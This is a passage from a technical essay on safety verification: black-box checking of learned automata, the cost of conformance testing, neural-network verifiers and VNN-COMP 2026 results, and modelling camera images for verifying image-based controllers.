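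The bound *n* is the hardest assumption to justify. If the software's behaviour depends on a 16-bit counter, it has at least 65,536 states. Peled and colleagues suggest that *n* can be an estimate of the control logic that matters for the requirement, since large parts of a system may be irrelevant to it. But a buyer who hasn't seen the design has little basis for such an estimate.

### The combination lock

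Peled and colleagues proved that a tester who can only run the software may need an enormous number of inputs. Their proof uses an automaton that works like a combination lock, with *n* states in a row and *p* possible inputs. In every state but the last, exactly one input leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the start. In the last state, the software hangs and accepts no more input. To reach it, the tester has to enter the right *n* − 1 inputs in succession.

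Suppose a tester wants to know whether some software can hang. The software in fact accepts every input in every state. The tester sends it fewer than p^(n−1) inputs and correctly concludes that it never hangs. With p possible inputs, there are p^(n−1) sequences of *n* − 1 inputs, and each input the tester sends completes at most one of them, so at least one sequence never occurs during the test.

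If the harmless software is replaced with a lock that opens only to that combination, the lock still accepts everything the tester sends. The tester therefore sees the same responses, sends the same inputs and reaches the same conclusion, which is now wrong. To never be wrong, a tester has to send at least p^(n−1) inputs. With a small change to the lock, Peled and colleagues extend this bound, up to a constant factor, to black-box checking of requirements in general.

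Choosing each input based on earlier responses doesn't help, because the responses are all the same until the lock opens. Someone who knows the combination can demonstrate the fault in *n* − 1 steps. Such faults are easy to imagine in practice. If the scanner had a ten-key pad and a four-digit service code that switched off its signals, a tester might need 10,000 inputs or more to discover the code. An eight-digit code would raise that to 100 million.

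### The cost of testing a learned model

That bound applies to a tester who starts with no knowledge. Once the learning program has an automaton with *l* states, step 4 only has to deal with the *n* − *l* additional states the software might have. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis compares these extra states to a combination lock attached to the known machine.

Comparing an automaton with software in this way is called conformance testing. Peled and colleagues use Vasilevskii and Chow's W-method. Each test begins with a sequence that leads to a known state, continues with up to *n* − *l* + 1 arbitrary inputs, and ends with a sequence that helps to identify the state the software has reached. There are *l* known states to start from, about p^(n−l+1) possible middle parts and up to *l* identifying sequences. Each test takes on the order of *n* inputs, so the total number of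 inputs is on the order of l²·n·p^(n−l+1).

For software with ten inputs and a learned model of 20 states, the formula gives these rough figures:

| Bound *n* | Extra states allowed | Input steps | Time at 1,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80,000 | 80 seconds |
| 22 | 2 | 8.8 million | 2.4 hours |
| 25 | 5 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 26 | 6 | 104 billion | 3.3 years |
| 28 | 8 | 11 trillion | 355 years |

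Each additional state that the analyst allows for multiplies the work roughly tenfold. An analyst who is sure that the software has at most 22 states can finish in an afternoon, but allowing for 28 would take about a million times as long, which is impractical.

A cautiously high bound *n* on the software's size adds testing time mainly when the software has no fault, because the tester then has to work through every size up to *n*. If there is a fault, the search ends when the tester finds it, and the exponential part of the worst-case time depends on the software's actual size rather than on the bound.

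If nobody can give a bound on the software's size, the tester can continue for as long as time allows. According to Peled and colleagues, if no fault has turned up by then, either the software meets the requirement, or both the software and its smallest counterexample are larger than a size that depends on how long the tester continued. A safety report could truthfully state this, though the size would often be small.

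### Most machines are not locks

Peled and colleagues call combination locks pathological and show that almost all automata are far easier to test. If the next state and output for each state and input are drawn at random, the share of automata in which a short test finds any error approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The length of this test grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton.

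The reason is that in almost all random automata, every reachable state can be reached in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. With ten inputs, going from a thousand states to a million only doubles the number of steps. Short input sequences are also enough to tell any two states apart.

This doesn't help a tester who has found no fault and wants to certify that there is none. The software might be one of the exceptions, and a lock that no test has opened gives the same outputs as a harmless machine. To rule this out, the tester still needs the full conformance test, whose complexity is exponential in *n* − *l*, as Peled and colleagues point out.

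The tester also can't treat "almost all" as a level of confidence, because programmers don't choose a program's transitions at random. Passwords, handshakes and start-up procedures all require particular inputs in a particular order. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes models of controllers from ASML, which makes lithography systems. Many inputs in these models lead to a dead end, and in one model about 100 inputs always do. This structure would be very rare in a random automaton, but it resembles a lock, where most inputs make no progress.

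### How quickly it finds faults in practice

Most people who used these techniques learned the complete model before checking the requirement. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how much sooner checking every intermediate model, as in the original proposal, finds faults. They also added a monitor that reports a violation as soon as any learning query produces one.

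Their 77 benchmark models came from real systems: Bluetooth devices, programs that implement the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and 30 ASML controllers from the industrial part of the 2019 RERS verification contest. Each model came with safety properties, and the researchers knew which ones it violated.

Where full learning was possible, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries that full learning needed. Most of the reduction was in conformance testing, where it needed 1.9% as many queries as full learning, compared with 27.2% as many learning queries. It also found 94% of the violations in the RERS set, which includes systems too large to learn completely. Models with about 29 states were enough to show that one of these controllers, which has 3,966 states, violates five of its 17 properties.

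In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation with a revised set-up. The figures changed to 3% of the queries, 96% of the RERS violations and about 14 states for the large controller. They also ran a tester that chose inputs at random but remembered which sequences it had already tried. For 48 selected violations, they allowed it ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. It found 32 of them, but only 17 in all 50 repetitions. Black-box checking, which uses the learned model to guide the tests, found all 48 every time. The comparison somewhat favours black-box checking, because the researchers had selected violations that it finds with low to moderate effort.

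These results are good evidence that the method finds faults quickly. A crude model is enough for that purpose because replaying each violation on the system confirms it. But a 14-state model leaves out most of what a 3,966-state system can do, so the system may still violate the other 12 properties even if the model satisfies them.

The researchers also skipped the step that would show that there were no faults. They simulated each system from a known model, so they could tell when the learned model was correct, and they stopped testing at that point. They explain that another round of their randomised tests would never have ended. The factory has no correct model to compare with, so it would have to decide when to stop testing.

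Even without that last round, black-box checking lost most of its advantage when there was no violation to find. Pellen and colleagues counted the queries each method needed to finish on 43 systems that satisfied at least one property and that full learning could handle. Black-box checking needed 92% as many queries as full learning on average, and for some systems it needed more.

A single run without a violation is also weak evidence. All 50 repetitions of black-box checking combined found 304 of the 310 known violations, but a single repetition found 278 on average, missing about one in ten.

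Learning from real software is also much slower than learning from a simulated model. Learning an SSH server took two days on the real implementation, about half of it spent testing the final model, compared with about 40 seconds in simulation. Pellen and colleagues say that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a bound on the number of states. They add that one might therefore argue that the main goal should be to find faults as quickly as possible.

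### What newer test suites change

Since conformance testing is the bottleneck, several researchers have tried to get more out of each test. They still need some assumption about the software because, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains, it might behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and then go wrong.

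One proposed assumption is that every state of the software lies within *k* inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. This avoids limiting the number of states directly, since every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. The W-method and several related methods provably cover this much larger class of software without any extra tests, but three other well-known methods don't always do so.

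One example is a learned model of a TCP server, with 55 states and 13 inputs. If the tests allow for two extra states, the old guarantee covers software with up to 57 states, while the new one covers software with up to 9,309, provided that none of those states is more than two inputs away from a known one. In the calculation with 20 known states and ten inputs, the ten billion steps would cover some software with about two million states, rather than only software with up to 25.

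The tests take as much effort as before, and that effort still grows exponentially with *k*. But the analyst now has to defend a claim about how deeply behaviour can be hidden rather than how much memory the software has. That may be easier for a short service menu, but not for a counter that causes a fault after a million readings. Testing is also practical only at small depths. Some benchmarks in the evaluation by Pellen and colleagues have up to 200 inputs, and for these they could run such tests only for *k* up to 2.

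Kruger and colleagues shorten the tests by leaving some inputs out of the middle part. Their example is a coffee machine with a coin slot and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In a partly learned model of the machine, the espresso and tea buttons do nothing, and leaving these two inputs out reduces the number of tests from 112 to 12. The model is wrong because the real espresso button works once the customer has paid two euros, but the 12 tests still expose this error.

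The shorter set guarantees a correct model only if the omitted inputs are irrelevant, which nobody can check in a black box. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix several shortened sets with the full one and favour whichever has exposed errors before. On 23 of the ASML controllers, their program learned 12 models correctly in at least 80% of its runs, while the standard method did so for three.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) uses the fact that some software, once it has reported an error, reports only errors from then on. A closed network connection is an example. For such software, tests can stop at the first error without losing their guarantee. Together with changes to the learning algorithm, this made learning about ten times faster with limited knowledge of which inputs cause errors, and several orders of magnitude faster with detailed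 knowledge. Before using this method in a safety analysis, the analyst would have to establish that errors are permanent. If the scanner software could recover from an error and then miss objects, the shortened tests would never reveal it.

### When the rest of the system is known

The factory knows how the arm and its controller work, so it doesn't need to learn models of them. In *Grey-Box Checking*, Elkind, Genest and colleagues adapt the method to systems with known and unknown parts. If the tester can run the unknown component on its own, the program learns a model of only that component, and the model checker examines it together with the model of the known parts.

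The number of tests then depends on the size of the component, not the system. If the software has at most five states and the rest of the cell has 50, the worst-case exponent is about 5. If the analyst treated the whole cell as one black box, the exponent could be as high as 250.

Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with a data-acquisition system that has a known interface but an unknown sensor and command unit. After a pause, the system must always resume before it next transmits data. The program's initial model allows the unknown parts to do anything at any time, and the model checker finds a violation that starts with the sensor reporting an error. A test of the sensor alone shows that it never reports an error as its first action, so the violation is a false alarm, and the program learns a better model of the sensor.

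Knowledge of the surroundings can also show that a fault in the component is harmless. Suppose the scanner software does ignore objects after someone presses the self-test button. If the button works only while the arm has no power, the fault never endangers the worker, and the check of the combined model will pass.

Testing is harder if the component runs only as part of the whole system, for example because both are on one chip. The known part may block the inputs that would reveal most about the unknown one. Elkind and colleagues proved that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of different inputs as well as the number of states. Using what is known about the system is still far better than treating all of it as unknown.

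The benefit of the extra knowledge varies a lot. For one version of a protocol that keeps shared memory consistent, it cut the number of tests from 46 million to 0.4 million and the time from 190 minutes to two. For a data-acquisition system, it only halved the number of tests.

Access to the source code removes the need for conformance testing. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, learn an automaton from recorded runs and then use it to derive conditions on the program. Each condition requires the automaton to have a transition matching every step the program can take next. A software verifier either proves the condition or returns a step that the automaton may lack, and the learning program adds it. Once all the conditions hold, the automaton includes everything the program can do with the observed variables,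 so it is a sound abstraction, and nobody has to guess a bound on the number of states. The factory can't do this without the source code, but the supplier could do it and deliver the automaton with the software.

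## Bounding a neural network whose weights are known

The weights of a neural network describe its entire calculation, so they should be as useful to an analyst as a program's source code. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

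Verifying a ReLU network is hard because there are so many cases to check. A ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed combination of on and off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check, but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) reports that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. As with finding the coarsest split of an abstraction, nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

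Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode one. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the condition above it computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, and 0 for every other true/false combination. For each variable x it also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when all these terms can be 0 at once, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

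This is a statement about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

### Intervals and straight lines

Verifiers calculate with sets of values instead of checking every combination. The fastest method is interval propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. If v lies in [l, u], then ReLU(v) lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. If a second value w lies in [m, n], then v − w lies in [l − n, u − m]. The calculation takes little more time than running the network.

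Interval propagation can give loose bounds when terms share an input. For example, suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval propagation gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This bound is sound, but it allows the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, which is impossible for any single x. If safety required a result below 0.5, the analyst would get a false alarm.

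Linear relaxations keep more of the connection between neurons by bounding each one between linear functions of the network's input instead of between two numbers. In the example, both ReLUs are active over the whole input range, so both terms equal x and the difference is x − x = 0.

A loss of precision occurs only at unstable neurons, which are on for some of the inputs and off for others. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compare the usual ways of handling them. For an input v between l < 0 and u > 0, all the linear methods use the same upper line, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

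ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as another method called CROWN, uses one line from below, either 0 or v. The triangle relaxation uses both. It is the tightest method that handles each neuron separately, because its three lines enclose the smallest convex shape around the ReLU's graph. (A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

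Now suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and two separate neurons compute the two terms. The upper line is (x + 1)/2. With 0 as the lower line, DeepPoly bounds the difference by (x + 1)/2 − 0, which reaches 1, so it does no better than intervals. The triangle relaxation also requires the second term to be at least x, which lowers the bound to 0.5, still above 0.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Splitting removes the remaining error. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and the difference is 0. For x between 0 and 1, both are on and it is 0 again. Branch-and-bound applies this idea to whole networks:

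1. Search for an input that breaks the requirement, usually by following the network's gradient. If the search finds one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise, compute bounds with a linear relaxation. If they satisfy the requirement, this case is closed.
3. If they don't, choose an unstable neuron and create two smaller cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Return to step 2 for each.

This is abstraction refinement again, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what the neurons mean. The analyst had to know about braking to split an abstract state of the robot cell, whereas here the program can always split on a neuron. Once every neuron in a case is stable, the network is linear there and the bounds are exact, so the method always finishes in principle. At worst, the number of cases it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

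Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give an idea of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, used only a gradient search and linear bounds, with no splitting. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines similar bounds with branch-and-bound, proved 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples (1,007 against 1,182) because finding them depends less on tight bounds.

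### What bounds alone cannot prove

A natural hope is that a better relaxation, or a network designed for easy analysis, would make splitting unnecessary. Several theorems limit this hope.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that interval propagation fails on a task with only three points on a line. The network must give the middle point a different label from its neighbours, and must give each point's label to the whole region around it, up to where the regions meet. For any ReLU network that does this, of any size or shape, there is a true statement about these regions that interval propagation cannot prove.

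Leaving gaps between the regions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, the network's output alternates between +1 and −1 at these points, and its sign must stay the same within a distance α of each, where α is at most 1. Networks with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but interval propagation cannot prove it for any such network when there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.5, that means nine or more points.

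An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, states that for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are correct to within that error. This does not contradict the later result, because the output passes through zero where two regions meet, and even a tiny error there can change its sign. An engineer who can accept a margin around the boundary may therefore still find a suitable network, but it may have to be much larger or deeper.

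The triangle relaxation handles more functions exactly, but it also has limits. For example, the larger of two numbers can be written as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y are both between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that for every finite ReLU network that computes this function, the triangle relaxation is inexact on some range of inputs.

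Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons together, and for max(x, y) they give exactly 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations are inexact for some networks, even with unlimited computing power.

Their example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. After the first layer and its ReLUs, the possible values of (u₁, u₂) include (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all possible values. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger.

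Handling several layers together doesn't solve this either. Mao and colleagues extended the proof to relaxations that cover any fixed share of the layers below 100%. They add layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of layers spans both halves of the example. A relaxation that covers all the layers is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem.

The theorems rule out a method that uses only convex bounds and always gets the exact answer, but a particular network may still be possible to verify. A loose bound is enough if the requirement leaves enough room. For example, an upper bound of 1.5 on max(x, y) proves that it stays within a limit of 2, but not within a limit of 1.2.

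### Getting exact answers back, at a price

Mao and colleagues also describe two ways to restore completeness, meaning exact bounds in every case. The first adds a few layers to the end of any ReLU network to cut off values outside its true output range. The network's real outputs never leave that range, so the layers don't change what it computes, but they remove the excess that the relaxation added. Building these layers requires knowing the exact range, which is what the verifier was supposed to find, and Mao and colleagues agree that the construction is impractical. But it shows that a network suited to multi-neuron bounds exists for every function that ReLU networks can compute, so training might find one.

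Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. Relusplitter, a program behind one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, does this deliberately by turning a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. How easily a tool can verify a network therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

The second way is to split the inputs, as branch-and-bound does, into parts small enough that each part's image stays convex through every layer. Multi-neuron bounds are then exact on each part. In the worst case they need no more parts than single-neuron bounds do, and in one example they need exponentially fewer. But each multi-neuron bound takes much longer to compute, and the number of parts can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

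Another option is to train a network so that simple bounds work well on it, but this lowers accuracy. According to the VNN-COMP report, an image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 85.4% of the test images correctly. For 60.3%, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 out of 255. When the allowed change was 8 out of 255, a network trained for it classified only 57.7% correctly, and the verifier could prove the result for only 34.6%. Mirman and colleagues put the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers on these images at over 95%.

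### When the network controls a machine

In these examples the network runs once. A network used as a controller runs many times a second, and each output affects its next input, so any overestimate in one bound is carried into the input range used to compute the next.

Suppose a cart's distance x from its target becomes x + u at each step, where the controller chooses the correction u = −0.5x. Each step halves the distance, so if x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between about −0.001 and 0.001 after ten steps. If an analyst instead bounds u first, between −0.5 and 0.5, and then adds that interval to the one for x, the result is [−1.5, 1.5]. This bound is too wide because the calculation allows a cart at +1 to receive the correction meant for a cart at −1. The bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps, so the analysis can't exclude a collision with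 a wall 50 units away.

Splitting the starting interval can reduce the uncertainty here, but it takes a lot of computation because each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. Keeping the uncertainty in each piece below ±0.01 after ten steps would require nearly 5,800 pieces. A system with four such variables would require about 10¹⁵.

Keeping the dependence between x and u works far better. The analyst writes the starting distance as x = a, where a is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The correction is then u = −0.5a, with the same a, so their sum is 0.5a. After ten steps the distance is a/1,024, which gives the true range.

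A real controller isn't exactly linear, so the tool has to add an error term. If it can show that u is always within 0.01 of −0.5x, the bound r on the distance becomes r' = 0.5r + 0.01 after each step. After ten steps the bound is about ±0.021. That is about 20 times the true range, but the bound doesn't keep growing, because each step halves the accumulated error before adding at most 0.01.

Tools differ in how they represent the dependence. Zonotopes are sums of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1, as in the example. Star sets also allow linear conditions linking these numbers. Taylor models use a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval, which suits curved motion better. According to Tran and Xiang, star sets can give exact results for ReLU controllers if the machine's motion is linear and proceeds in discrete steps. In other cases the error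 terms accumulate, and they warn that over-approximation methods may then work only for small sets of starting states. The emergency-braking and cruise-control systems they mention had controllers with 50 to 200 neurons.

These calculations also cover only a limited number of steps. A proof for all time needs an invariant, as in the robot cell. The analyst then checks only a single step from the states that satisfy it, so errors do not build up. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks use this idea by combining the controller, a model of the machine's motion and a learned safety or stability condition in a single network. One covers small control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 of its instances. The other concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. Two tools solved all 80 of its instances, while the next best solved nine. A small neural network fitted to the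 equations of flight models the drone's motion, so the proof applies to that approximation.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on neural controllers in a loop with a machine. In the latest round, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, compared with five tools on the same number in 2025 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times, for example on a standard problem in which a controller has to steady an oscillating cart. But few teams take part, so there is much less evidence about how these tools perform than about tools that check a network on its own.

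### How large a network can tools handle?

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 questions about 467 networks in its regular track. The organisers ran all tools on rented computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The overall share is somewhat flattering, because almost a third of the questions concerned one type of very small network that classifies sentences. Without these, α,β-CROWN solved 90.9%. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

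| What the network does | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences for a chatbot filter | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifies small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
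| Recognises traffic signs (weights of ±1) | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN usually needed only a few seconds.

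A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property it was given for VGG16. This was partly because some of those properties let only a single pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons, and it grows with the range of inputs the proof has to cover.

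For image networks, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The questions about vision transformers allowed each colour value to change by 1 out of 255, which nobody would notice. Properties of the control networks are closer to real safety requirements because these networks' few inputs, such as speeds and distances, have a physical meaning.

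Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller event under nearly the same rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools competed, and α,β-CROWN won that year too. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 between the two years. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants to be included in that track. VGG16 and a set of power-grid networks moved there from the extended track, which suggests that more teams now expect to handle them.

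### Wrong answers

A verifier can have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and give 10 for a correct one. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false claim of safety only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in 2026. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58, nearly all on the sentence networks. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark where its developers had hidden counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which placed second and third, had none.

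A score table doesn't distinguish proofs from good guesses that nobody has refuted, so a tool can avoid penalties without proving its answers are right. SobolBox runs the network as a black box on well-spread sample points and searches for extreme outputs. It reports a property as true if no output within the range it found would violate the property. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox correctly reported 115 of the 139 true aircraft properties without a penalty, but it received two penalties on a benchmark of image generators.

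ACT came tenth overall and solved only a quarter of the questions about classifying images into 100 classes. But it reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug that the benchmark didn't catch. Its creators removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. An analyst would need to confirm these results with a second tool before relying on them.

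Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so the two can disagree close to a boundary. On an adaptive cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. Neither tool was penalised. The rules allow such a conflict when the counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Engineers can protect themselves by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need. In the longer term, the organisers want to make tools supply proofs that a separate program can check.

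### Compared with networks in use

Existing tools can already analyze some networks of practical interest. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts as a realistic example for future avionics, and seven tools answered all 62 questions about them. A controller or predictor with a few hundred thousand parameters and a modest number of inputs is a reasonable candidate for a proof.

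The competition usually uses reduced versions of perception networks. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. The YOLOv2 benchmark replaces the main part of the object detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. VGG16 is a full-sized network, but it dates from 2014. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16.

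The factory's person detector is probably closer in size to VGG16 than to the aircraft networks. A verifier might be able to prove that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph makes the network miss the worker. But that proof would cover only images almost identical to the photograph, so it would no longer apply once the worker took a step.

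## Modelling what a camera feeds to a neural network

A verifier bounds a network's output over a set of inputs that the analyst has to supply. For a controller that reads speeds and distances, a few intervals are enough. For the robot cell's person detector, the set would have to contain every image the camera could produce for a given position of the worker. If *s* is the state and *e* is everything else that affects the picture, the camera produces an image *P*(*s*, *e*), and the analyst needs the images for all possible *e*. The analyst can't derive them from an equation, because nobody can write down *P* or list every *e*.

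An aircraft that steers itself on the ground by camera poses the same problem. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that the analyst would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that looks like a runway.

### Why small pixel changes are not enough

The local robustness proofs in VNN-COMP cover every image that differs from one photograph by at most a fixed amount per pixel. This set of images is a reasonable model of sensor noise but a poor model of movement.

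Suppose the worker, in white overalls, stands on a black floor, and the camera records a single row of pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The overalls fill the row from the left up to position *x*, and pixel 3 covers the stretch from 3 to 4. With the edge at *x* = 3.5, the pixels to the left of pixel 3 are 1, pixel 3 is 0.5 and the rest are 0. If the worker moves by up to half a pixel either way, pixel 3 takes every value from 0 to 1 and no other pixel changes. A ball around the image at *x* = 3.5 needs a radius of 0.5 to include all these images. But a ball that large also includes a uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, and the proof fails because no detector can find the worker in it.

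If the camera's view is 4 m wide and the image is 224 pixels across, half a pixel covers 9 mm. At 20 images a second, the worker walks 80 mm between images. The VNN-COMP vision transformer benchmarks allowed pixel values to change by up to 1/255, less than a hundredth of the radius needed here.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) observe in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that when a camera moves, even a slight change in its angle can alter every pixel. A ball around the original image large enough to include the new one would therefore be too loose to prove anything.

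### Moving shapes across the picture

The true set of images in the example is simple once *x* appears in the description: pixel 3 equals *x* − 3, and the other pixels are constant. A geometric model does this for a whole picture. Estornell and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Cut the scene into objects. Each has its own picture and a mask, which records the pixels it covers.
2. State how each object moves with the system's state. In Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms, the first arm's picture rotates with its joint. The second arm's picture rotates too, and shifts to wherever the first arm ends.
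3. For a range of states, bound every pixel of each object and mask between two linear functions of the rotation and shift.
4. Put the layers together. With one object in front of a background, a pixel's brightness is *αy* + (1 − *α*)*b*, where *α* is the mask, *y* the object's brightness and *b* the background's.
5. Pass the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get the possible next states, then repeat.

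The result is a sound over-approximation of the states the system can reach, provided the camera's images consist of these shapes moving in this way. Estornell and colleagues computed such sets several steps ahead for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the images took between 4 and 26 seconds at the largest size. For two of the three problems, no earlier method could produce a sound reachable set under such transformations for even one step. The sets widen with time, most visibly for Acrobot's second arm.

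These scenes are computer drawings of rigid parts on a plain background. The method requires a scene that can be separated into objects, and the experiments include only movement, with no change in brightness. A delivery cart seen from above might fit this description, but a worker who bends, turns and casts a shadow doesn't. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

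### Networks that draw the images

A learned surrogate, a simpler model fitted to observed behaviour, can handle richer scenes. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for the aircraft. In such a network, a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training improves both. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two latents, which are extra numbers that select among the possible images for one state. The latents mainly reflect the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

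Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, which is small enough for existing tools to analyse. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering commands possible in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of the centre line's direction, would be near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

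In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replace a requirement on all images of a car 5 m ahead, which nobody can formalise, with one on all images their generator can produce for that distance. They acknowledge that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Their technical contribution is to keep the dependence between state and command, as in the earlier cart example, by treating generator, controller and motion as one network and chaining several steps together. On the aircraft problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On a new emergency-braking problem, the older method could not prove any state safe.

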